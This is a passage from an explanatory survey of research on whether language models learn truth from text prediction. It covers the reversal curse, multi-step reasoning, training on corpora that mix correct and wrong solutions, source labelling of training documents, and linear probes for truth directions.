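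Models have trouble recalling even a single fact when the question reverses the order in which they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who composed the work, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of celebrities, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. When "A is B" is in the prompt, models infer "B is A" without difficulty.

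Written reasoning helps here only if the model happens to recall the fact in the direction in which it was learned. A model that writes "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can then infer who her son is, but nothing in the question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" points to Tom Cruise. Evans remarked that it can be very difficult to know which facts to retrieve. Changes to training can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got much better results on reversal tasks by training models on text both forwards and backwards.

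Written reasoning helps far more when the question leads to one fact and that fact leads to another. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. All four models answered well when they could write the intermediate step and did no better than chance when they could not. But models could combine two new facts without writing the intermediate step if both were in the same training document or the same prompt, and they could also combine a new fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

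Part of the difficulty may be that models find the first fact too late in their layers to look up the second. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes research by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University on questions such as who is the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Models readily found Stevie Wonder, but they tended to use the first half of their layers, which left fewer for finding his mother. Once a model has written "Stevie Wonder", it can start the second search from the bottom layer. This may not be the whole explanation, because Balesni and colleagues trained a model to store the first kind of fact in lower layers and the second kind in higher ones, and it still could not combine them.

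Recent models need the written step less often. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without writing out any steps, GPT-4 got 9.7% of such two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right with a string of filler numbers before the answer, and 46% and 18% without it. Every model was at or near chance on four steps. The improvement from filler does not contradict the rotation experiment, because filler gives a model more room for parallel work within a pass but does not add passes that build on each other. The extra room can help when the steps are few enough to fit in one pass.

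A model can also fail to draw the right conclusion when the premises are in its prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. He gave them three people's birth years, including Ann's, and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were mixed in.

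### Why separate facts are so common

Documents usually cover a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages describe the climate of "France's capital". Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that chains of thought are useful because they connect such clusters. If A affects C only through B, a model can estimate the link between A and C without ever having seen them together:

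P(C | A) = Σ P(C | *b*) × P(*b* | A), summed over the possible values *b* of B

Suppose B is true in 90% of the cases where A is true, and C is true in 80% of the cases where B is true and 10% of the cases where B is false. The probability of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that answers directly tends to give the overall frequency of C instead, which is only 0.24 if B is true in 20% of all cases.

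To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues built ten random networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. For each network they trained a small transformer on a million samples. Every sample showed only a neighbourhood of connected variables, and for 25 strongly related pairs, no sample showed both variables. They then gave a model the value of one variable in such a pair and asked for the probability of the other.

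The models came much closer to the true probability when they first generated values for other variables of their own choosing than when they answered directly. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. Reasoning also helped little when each sample showed nearly all the variables, or for pairs that the model had often seen together. It failed when the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the model had learned no reliable links to chain together. Models that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to become as accurate as models that combined local samples with reasoning, even when they were trained on samples that showed the pairs together.

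All the samples in this experiment were accurate. A model that had learned a false link between two variables could chain it with other links in the same way.

### When remembered claims conflict

Suppose a model writes down three claims from memory:

1. Summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun.
2. The Earth is nearest the Sun in January.
3. Canada has summer in July and winter in January.

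The three claims cannot all be true, because any two of them contradict the third. Claims 1 and 2 imply that Canada has summer in January, claims 1 and 3 imply that the Earth is nearest the Sun in July, and claims 2 and 3 imply that summer does not come when the Earth is nearest the Sun.

All three arguments are valid, which means that if their premises are true, their conclusions must be true. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Only the argument from claims 2 and 3 is sound. A model can check validity from the text it has written, but it cannot determine by logic alone which premises are true, or therefore which claim to drop.

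To choose, the model needs some idea of how reliable each claim is. If it treats the claims as independent, learning that at least one is false changes its confidence in each as follows:

P(claim | not all true) = (P(claim) − P(all true)) / (1 − P(all true))

The table applies this to two imaginary models. Both are 70% confident of the popular claim about distance, but they differ in how well they remember the date in January.

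| Claim | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun | 70% | 49% | 70% | 20% |
| The Earth is nearest the Sun in January | 60% | 32% | 90% | 73% |
| Canada has summer in July and winter in January | 99% | 98% | 99% | 97% |

Both models notice the same contradiction and reason correctly about it. Model B drops the misconception, and model A drops a true claim.

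Recalling more facts can help. Suppose model A also recalls, with 99% confidence, that Australia and Canada have summer at opposite times of year. As in the opening example, this contradicts the claim about distance. The model's confidence in that claim falls to about 1%, and its confidence in the January date returns to 59%. So the outcome depends on which facts the model writes down and how confident it is in them, and both come from training. A real model may also mainly produce reasons to keep its initial claim.

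### Why reasoning cannot find a birthday

Philosophers call a fact contingent if it could have been otherwise. A person's birthday is an example. To deduce it, a model needs premises that rule out every other date, such as the birthday of the person's twin and the fact that both were born on the same day. Those premises are contingent too, and the model must have got them from somewhere.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this more general. Let *W* be a fact about the world, *M* the model's weights and prompt taken together, and *T* the text it generates. The model produces *T* from *M*, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with *W*. It follows that

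I(*W*; *T*) ≤ I(*W*; *M*)

Here I(*W*; *T*) is the mutual information between the fact and the text, the average number of bits by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the fact. The generated text can carry no more information about the world than the weights and the prompt do.

A birthday that could equally be any of 365 dates has an uncertainty of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If the prompt gives the month as March, 31 dates remain and the uncertainty is about 5.0 bits. If nothing else in the prompt or the weights contains information about the date, no chain of thought can reduce the uncertainty further. The model may write the right date by luck, but it would write each of the other 30 just as often.

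If training gave a model no information about which claims are true, reasoning without outside help could not create it. This is a serious problem for the view that models reach the truth only by reasoning. Anyone who relies on a chain of thought for a question of fact is also relying on what the model learned by predicting text, or on whoever supplied the prompt.

But the inequality doesn't account for how hard it is to extract information. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, yet most people would have to work them out. In the rotation task, the prompt determined the final orientation, but models without their chain could only guess. Mathematical questions are generally like this, because the answer follows from the question and a set of axioms. Prystawski's experiment showed that information in the weights can also be hard to extract. The models had learned enough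 to relate two variables they had never seen together, but they did so poorly unless they first generated the variables in between.

### Errors along the chain

A longer chain of thought can reach more distant conclusions, but it also offers more opportunities for mistakes. If each of *k* steps has an independent chance *p* of being correct, the chance that they are all correct is *p*^*k*. For 30 steps at 98% each,

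0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

To get all 30 steps right 90% of the time, a model would need to be right on about 99.65% of individual steps.

He and colleagues also gave the rotation task in ordinary words to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. If each rotation had the same independent chance of error, accuracy after eight would be 0.62², or 38%, so it fell somewhat faster than the formula predicts. The prompt had to list the effect of each rotation on every orientation, so some errors may have come from having to search a longer prompt.

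Under this formula, long chains can still succeed if each step is reliable enough. The small transformers in the same study learned to do each step almost perfectly, and they completed all of the 128-step problems. With an error rate of just 0.1% per step, they would have completed only 88%. A wrong step also does not always lead to a wrong answer, since a model may correct the mistake or never use the result.

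A model can go back and check its steps. Suppose it finds and corrects four out of five wrong steps and leaves the right ones alone. The error rate then falls from 2% to 0.4% per step, and the chance of completing all 30 steps correctly rises from 55% to 89%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes one way to do this. The model writes one reasoning step per paragraph, so it can later give the number of the step it thinks is wrong and start again from there.

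Such checks work best when the steps are small. According to He and colleagues, a checker that reads a chain in a single pass can grade it if each step follows easily from the question and a few earlier steps. If a step leaves out a long calculation, the checker has to redo that calculation, which may not fit in one pass. Checking a chain that contains only its conclusion is as hard as solving the problem.

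The model can also write several chains and compare their answers. In the network experiment, Prystawski and colleagues averaged over ten chains because single chains varied a lot, and the error fell quickly as the number of chains grew. For a yes-or-no question, the jury theorem applies to chains as it does to documents, if the chains' errors are independent.

But chains from one model share its weights. If a model has wrongly learned that the Earth is nearest the Sun in July, most of its chains will contain that date, and a majority vote will favour whatever follows from it. A check by the same model is likely to accept the date too. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Communications of the ACM that language models cannot guarantee their own correctness, and he favours pairing them with outside tools, such as the proof checker that Google's AlphaProof uses for mathematics.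 An almanac could be used to check the date in this example.

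## Models trained from scratch on true and false text

Experimenters can test the pessimistic argument directly by writing the training text themselves. They then know how often each true and false statement appears, so they can calculate what a model would do if it only repeated what it had read, and compare that with what it does. They cannot do this with ordinary web text, since nobody knows how many pages wrongly say that summer happens because the Earth is closer to the Sun.

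### Problems with one right and one wrong solution

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with the steps written out in English. Both solutions had the same format, and nothing marked which was correct.

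In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which multiplies only the first term in the brackets. This is a coherent error, meaning a false rule or story applied consistently.

Krestnikov then compared the probability that each model gave to the correct solution with the probability it gave to all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written:

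share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong solution *i*))

Half of the solutions to each problem were correct, so a model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would have a share of exactly 50%. This is the null value, expected from a model with no preference for correct solutions.

The usual method compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the correct one is more probable. This exaggerates any preference for correct answers when an error can take many forms. Krestnikov's problems had 12 possible random errors on average. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and, because it hasn't memorised which error appeared, spreads the other 50% evenly over 12 errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution is more probable in every comparison, even though the model gives right and wrong solutions equal probability overall.

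The two measures gave very different results:

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise comparisons won | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share | Coherent errors: share, equal lengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

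With random errors, only the largest model assigned more than half of the probability to correct solutions. Their share was 59.0%, but the model's pairwise score was 87.4%, about four times as far above 50%. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, from a different generator, gave correct solutions almost the same share, 59.4%. On that corpus, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters.

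Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. This lowers their shares, so a low share doesn't mean that a small model preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a corpus without any false rule, the largest gave correct solutions 99.7% of the probability and the smallest only 64.1%. The smallest models could therefore slightly prefer correct solutions in a way the measure doesn't detect.

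No model showed a preference for correct solutions over coherent errors. Most of the shortfall below 50% comes from length, because the false solutions were on average about half a character shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. The shares came closer to 50% when all the solutions to a problem were the same length.

Krestnikov also tested consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose. He made false versions of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs in which, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and false versions gave the true paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs. The pairwise method is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

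The largest model was trained on unlabeled text in which right and wrong solutions were equally common, yet it assigned higher probability to the right ones. The strict form of the pessimistic conclusion is therefore wrong. But the advantage was modest, and it disappeared when the errors were consistent.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Krestnikov started from the idea that training compresses text. A few rules generate all the correct solutions, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A coherent false rule can be as short as the true one, so compression favours neither. If this explanation is right, the model should give more probability to true answers over false ones as the false rule gets more complicated.

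An earlier version of the paper claimed that this happens, but Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim. The main evidence for it came from corpora with several false rules, where the generator picked one at random for each problem. Adding a second rule raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, while the share stayed at 48%. With ten rules, the pairwise score reached 90% and the share fell to 39%. The extra rules had spread the probability of a false answer over more answers without moving any of it to the correct one.

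A second experiment used a single false rule, which added a number from a stored table to the result of a multiplication. Krestnikov varied the table's length from 1 to 64 entries. When he compared the correct solution only with the wrong one in the corpus, the largest model's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. But when he counted every wrong solution the table could produce, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The longer table had only made it harder for the model to predict which wrong answer would appear.

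He has also withdrawn two other claims from the earlier version. One was that models prefer coherent errors to correct solutions, but this apparent preference turned out to be an effect of length. The other was that models of every size prefer correct solutions to random errors.

One result of the table experiment does not fit the general pattern. A table with a single entry is a coherent false rule, since it adds the same number every time. Yet correct solutions had a share of 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, which may have made it inconsistent with the surrounding arithmetic. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which properties of a false rule keep correct solutions from gaining the larger share.

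A further experiment varied how easily a model could predict the wrong answer. Each problem had about 17.5 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov changed only how the corpus chose among them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. A rule of this kind might add 7 to the result whenever that number ends in 3. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits, and the hardest used a formula involving every number, which no model learned. The table shows the share of the correct answer on new problems, for solutions of equal length:

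| How the corpus chose its wrong answer | 418 million parameters | 474 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula that no model learned | 56.1% | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 47.6% | 48.8% | – |
| By the sum of two last digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | – |
| By one last digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One coherent rule for all problems | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.3% |
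| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% |

At 474 million parameters, replacing random errors with the easiest pattern moved the share from about 5 points above the null to 7 points below it. The same contrast appeared at 3.08 billion parameters, so it is not limited to tiny models.

At 474 million parameters, the models still favoured the correct answer on average. It received about 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the pattern selected. Among all the answers, the correct one had about 43% of the probability, the selected wrong answer about a quarter, and the remaining wrong answers about a third between them. The models may have moved towards the false system, or they may just have become less sure of their arithmetic. We cannot tell which from Krestnikov's saved results. The corpora also contained different problems, so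 the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic to begin with.

### Frequency and cross-checks

When an error is coherent, its frequency in the training data strongly affects how often models prefer it. In corpora where 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, they did so in 90% of pairs. This is close to the pessimists' expectation that models favor an error because most of the text contains it.

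Random errors did much less damage. Krestnikov gave the 86-million-parameter model up to four wrong solutions for every correct one:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

Some of the growing gap comes from differences in solution length. When solutions were the same length, the correct one was still 11 points above the expected share when it appeared with four errors.

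A real corpus also contains text that contradicts a false rule. For example, travel guides that mention Christmas on an Australian beach contradict the claim that distance from the Sun causes summer. An appendix to Krestnikov's paper reports a similar test, which adds checks from other kinds of problem to the tasks with coherent errors. With the checks, correct solutions won 71% of pairwise comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47% without them, and 61% in the largest, up from 51%.

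If this result holds up, it would be important evidence for the optimists, because it suggests that models favor a consistent falsehood less when other text can expose it. But Krestnikov measured only pairwise comparisons here and did not calculate the share. A wrong answer may fail a check in several ways, which would give the error more forms and raise the pairwise score by itself. The experiment needs to be repeated using the share, which is the better measure.

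### Scattered errors and the most probable answer

Splitting probability among many errors misleads an experimenter testing whether a model prefers the truth, but it can help a user who only wants a correct answer. A model that always writes its most probable answer can be right even when the correct answer has well under half of the probability, as long as each individual error is less probable.

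Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with invented facts. They created simulated experts who each got some facts right and made random mistakes on the rest, such as naming the wrong country. They then trained GPT-2, a small model already trained on English text, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the time, the model's most probable answers were right more than 80% of the time. When the model instead chose answers at random according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

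In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in chess. They trained a transformer on game records, and it sometimes played better than every player in those records when it favoured its most probable moves.

Shared misconceptions would undo this gain, as they would in any majority vote. Abreu and colleagues argue that even then a model can do better than its sources if people write more about subjects they know well, for example if astronomers write most of the text about the seasons.

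Krestnikov's models also produced more correct solutions when the errors in their corpus were random. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, while those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. These figures measure what the models wrote, not how they divided their probability among possible answers, so the scattering of random errors may explain part of the gap.

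### From small models to large ones

Small models trained on artificial text are useful because an experimenter can count every string in the corpus and retrain a model with one thing changed. A single clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that prediction can only reproduce frequencies. The results with coherent errors also refute the claim that prediction always favours the truth.

Such experiments are much weaker evidence of how strong these effects are in a commercial model, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design had a share of 51.2% against random errors, while a model of nearly the same size with the newer Qwen3 design had 56.8%.

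True answers also have an advantage in mathematics that they lack in other subjects, because they follow rules. A model that has learned to multiply can predict the correct answer to a new multiplication but not somebody's random slip. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no such rule, while some popular myths do follow simple rules. For example, the myth that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun is easier to state than the effect of the Earth's tilted axis, and people apply it consistently.

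In experiments on large models, by contrast, the training text is realistic but nobody controls what is true in it. Wen and colleagues could at least compare copies of one model, Olmo 3, from different points in pretraining, and they found that the copies switched between what is true and what sounds true. They used only copies from the general stage, when the training text came in random order, so a planned change in the mixture could not explain the switching.

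The test of truth used 287 surprising truths, such as the fact that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions, such as the claim that frogs are reptiles. The prompt contained labelled examples such as "Crocodiles are reptiles" (true) and "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). A model could continue the pattern either by judging whether the new claim was true or by judging whether it sounded like the true examples. A model that tended to answer "true" would do better on the surprising truths and worse on the misconceptions, so the two results need to be read together.

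The researchers also wrote 600 puzzles that set a quick, intuitive answer against one that takes some reasoning. These were variations on three well-known problems:

| Puzzle | Intuitive answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| *M* machines make *M* widgets in *T* minutes. How long do *N* machines take to make *N* widgets? | *N* minutes | *T* minutes |
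| A patch of lilies doubles every day and covers a pond in *D* days. When did it cover half? | *D*/2 days | *D* − 1 days |

The prompt asked for just a number, so the models could not reason in writing. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly gave the intuitive answer to both the lily puzzle and the bat-and-ball puzzle. The 32-billion-parameter model switched between answers mainly after it had been trained on a large amount of text.

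The switches could be extreme. In a related test, the prompt gave a series of sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next sum rather than continue the count. The larger model was right 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations for the switching:

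- Difficulty following instructions could make scores fluctuate, so for these tests the team compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of grading what the model wrote.
- The steady benchmark scores show that the model was not generally losing and regaining its abilities.
- A small change in probability can flip an answer from right to wrong. But the switching remained when the team measured the difference between the two probabilities.
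- One further training step hardly changed the answers, even with unusually large adjustments to the weights. Averaging the weights of five copies reduced the switching but did not remove it.
- Apertus, another family of open models, showed the same behaviour at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The team suggests that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for limited space in the weights, and that the text a model was recently trained on determines which the model uses. As a small test, they continued training one copy on text selected to favour either real arithmetic or the counting shortcut, and its behaviour became stable in the intended direction. They did not try this with the test of truth, so the explanation remains a conjecture there.

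The switching offers some support to both sides. Learning to predict text taught the larger model to separate surprising truths from misconceptions, but the training did not make this ability permanent.

### Learning which sources are truthful

Training a model to predict text may teach it which sources to follow, even if it does not reliably lead the model to favour true statements. Joshi and colleagues showed in an arithmetic experiment that models can extend a truthful "persona" to new questions. They also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

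In one set of models, two of the four invented agents were truthful about nearly everything and the other two about almost nothing. In the other set, each agent was truthful about different operators. A probe on the activations just before an answer could predict whether the answer would be true more accurately in the first set than in the second, where its success also varied much more. Truthful sources again had to resemble each other for the model to treat them as a group. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows in a one-layer model how an internal separation of true from false can arise when true statements tend to appear together.

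Joshi and colleagues also found that their models computed both the true and the false answer before giving one. Whichever agent's name came first, a probe could recover the true answer from the activations at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time. It recovered answers to unrelated operations less than 50% of the time. This fits the earlier reply to Brette that a model of a contradictory corpus must be able to produce both sides. It also suggests that further training may only need to change which answer the model gives.

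They tested that idea on Alpaca, the larger model they trained on true answers to TruthfulQA questions. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers to the remaining questions truthful before the training and 74% after it, a bigger improvement than in the human ratings mentioned earlier. Training on false answers instead lowered the share from 39% to 10%. Training on a fifth of the original examples improved truthfulness as much as training on all of them, and truthfulness also rose in categories of question that the team had left out of the training.

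*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that training a model to reject a few hundred wrong answers improved its accuracy more than training it on thousands of correct ones. Wrong answers to training questions contain little information about the test questions, so the model must already have had much of the information it needed.

But the training moved Alpaca just as easily towards falsehood, which means that pretraining had not fixed it on either truth or falsehood. Part of what it had learned was also about the question rather than the facts. A probe predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. The F1 score combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, and 100% is perfect. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in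 it. A model can answer a conspiratorial question with a conspiracy theory by recognising the kind of text, whether or not it also represents what is true.

### Labelling text with its source

A developer can also label each training document with its source. In earlier work with Yuanzhi Li, Allen-Zhu measured how many facts small models could store when most of their training text was junk. One eighth of the text consisted of biographies of invented people, each repeated 100 times during training. The rest described so many other people that the same person rarely appeared twice. The junk reduced the amount the models learned from the repeated biographies by a factor of up to 20. When every repeated biography began with a special token, the reduction was only a factor of two.

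The models learned that the token marked useful text without any explicit signal. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend putting a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of every training document, so that a model can learn which sites are rich in knowledge. But the junk in their experiment was no less true than the useful text, only less repetitive. A model might treat a conspiracy site that repeats the same claims as just as useful.

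Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the method on real web text. Each document began with its website's domain name for the first 90% of training, and the names were left out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then did as well, on average across ten benchmarks, as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. The final stage was necessary because a model trained with domain names throughout did much worse without them. Its score on one set of science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%.

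On TruthfulQA, the model trained with domain names scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for an ordinary model. An ordinary model with more training text reached 37.8%, so most of the gain may reflect more efficient learning. The team also trained each model only once. Adding a domain name to the question had a clearer effect. On common-sense questions, the model trained with domain names scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, and 54.7% with no address. The model had learned to give better answers in one setting than in another, which is consistent with the earlier example of textbooks and forums.

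The label seems to work by grouping documents from the same source, since Gao and colleagues found that meaningless codes in place of the addresses also worked. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), full web addresses let a model match the usual performance with 40% less text, while labels giving a document's topic or a score for its educational quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that both the site's name and the rest of the address contribute. *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping the source of news articles brings a small but consistent benefit when the right answer depends on the country. Developers of large models have begun to use such labels too. In the training text of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each document begins with its type, language, subject area and source.

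Training with source labels can also make a model worse at recognising a source when the label is missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* tested this with sentences from artificial grammars, where the label showed which set of rules had produced a sentence. Given five symbols and no label, models trained without labels continued the sentence correctly 81% of the time, while models trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, both were right just over 80% of the time. The problem arose even though half of the second group's training sentences had no label. It could affect chatbots, because people's questions are often short and rarely come with a label.

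Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied how a model could learn which labels to trust by predicting text. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. One kind stated who an alias stood for, such as Cleopatra for "xyz". Each of these statements began with one of two meaningless labels. The other kind contained questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did for a living. Statements with the first label always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements with the second never did.

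The team then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions and answers to check them against. When asked about these aliases, the model relied more on statements with the first tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it also occurred in models trained from scratch. The effect became noticeable only at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did even better on statements with a tag it had never seen before, which remains unexplained.

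This offers a solution to the problem with the textbooks and forums, since a model can learn to rely on a source whose statements help it predict other documents. But which source it learns to rely on depends on what those documents contain. If the questions and answers had contained the false identities, the model would have learned from the same training to rely on the false source.

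## Signs of truth in internal states and confidence

In experiments with controlled training text, researchers mostly evaluate a model by the text it generates or the probabilities it assigns to text. They can also record a model's activations as it processes a statement, before it generates any reasoning, and check whether true and false statements produce different activation patterns.

### How a linear probe works

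Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard procedure. They give a model equal numbers of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at the full stop, when the model has read the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 activations there. For each layer, the researchers fit a linear probe to 70% of the statements:

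p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

Here *h* is the list of activations for one statement, *μ* is the average list over all the training statements, and *w* is a list of weights. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts *w* until statements labeled "true" score high and the others score low. Researchers call *w* a truth direction.

They then test the probe on the other 30% of the statements. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

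A probe's high accuracy on the kind of statements it was trained on is weak evidence that it detects truth, because it may have learned some other feature that correlates with the labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10, they mislabeled almost all negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds correctly.

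Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that some probes detect a close association, such as the one between Paris and France, which makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. This association also affects how probable a sentence is. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the sentence false. A probe that works on both sets therefore measures more than how probable a sentence is.

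A probe that seems to detect truth in a model's internal states could still be measuring what people commonly believe. Almost everyone who writes about Paris puts it in France, so testing the probe on statements about cities can't distinguish the two. That requires testing it on popular misconceptions, such as the belief that seasons are caused by changes in Earth's distance from the Sun.

### Early evidence

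Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without using any labels. They answered each question with both "yes" and "no", and searched for a direction that treated the two answers as opposites. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the "yes" and "no" versions are true, their method minimises

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

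The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The method was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The method does not identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so the researchers scored whichever assignment was more accurate. They also tried to mislead the models by putting questions with wrong answers in the prompt. Most models were not misled, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

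The formula does not refer to truth, so any feature that is opposite for the two answers would satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the obvious difference between the two versions, their wording, and then finds the next most prominent difference, which may not be knowledge.

Marks and Tegmark used labels and also tested whether the activations affected the model's judgement. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence moved the model's judgement towards "true". Both sentences end with the same words, so the activations there must also contain information about the earlier words. This counts against Mácha's view that models represent only tokens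 and nothing about whole statements.

### Why prediction might produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that represents the moon-landing claim as false can better predict the flat-Earth claim.

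Their evidence from real text is weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so events that an article correctly reports as not having happened are also marked false.

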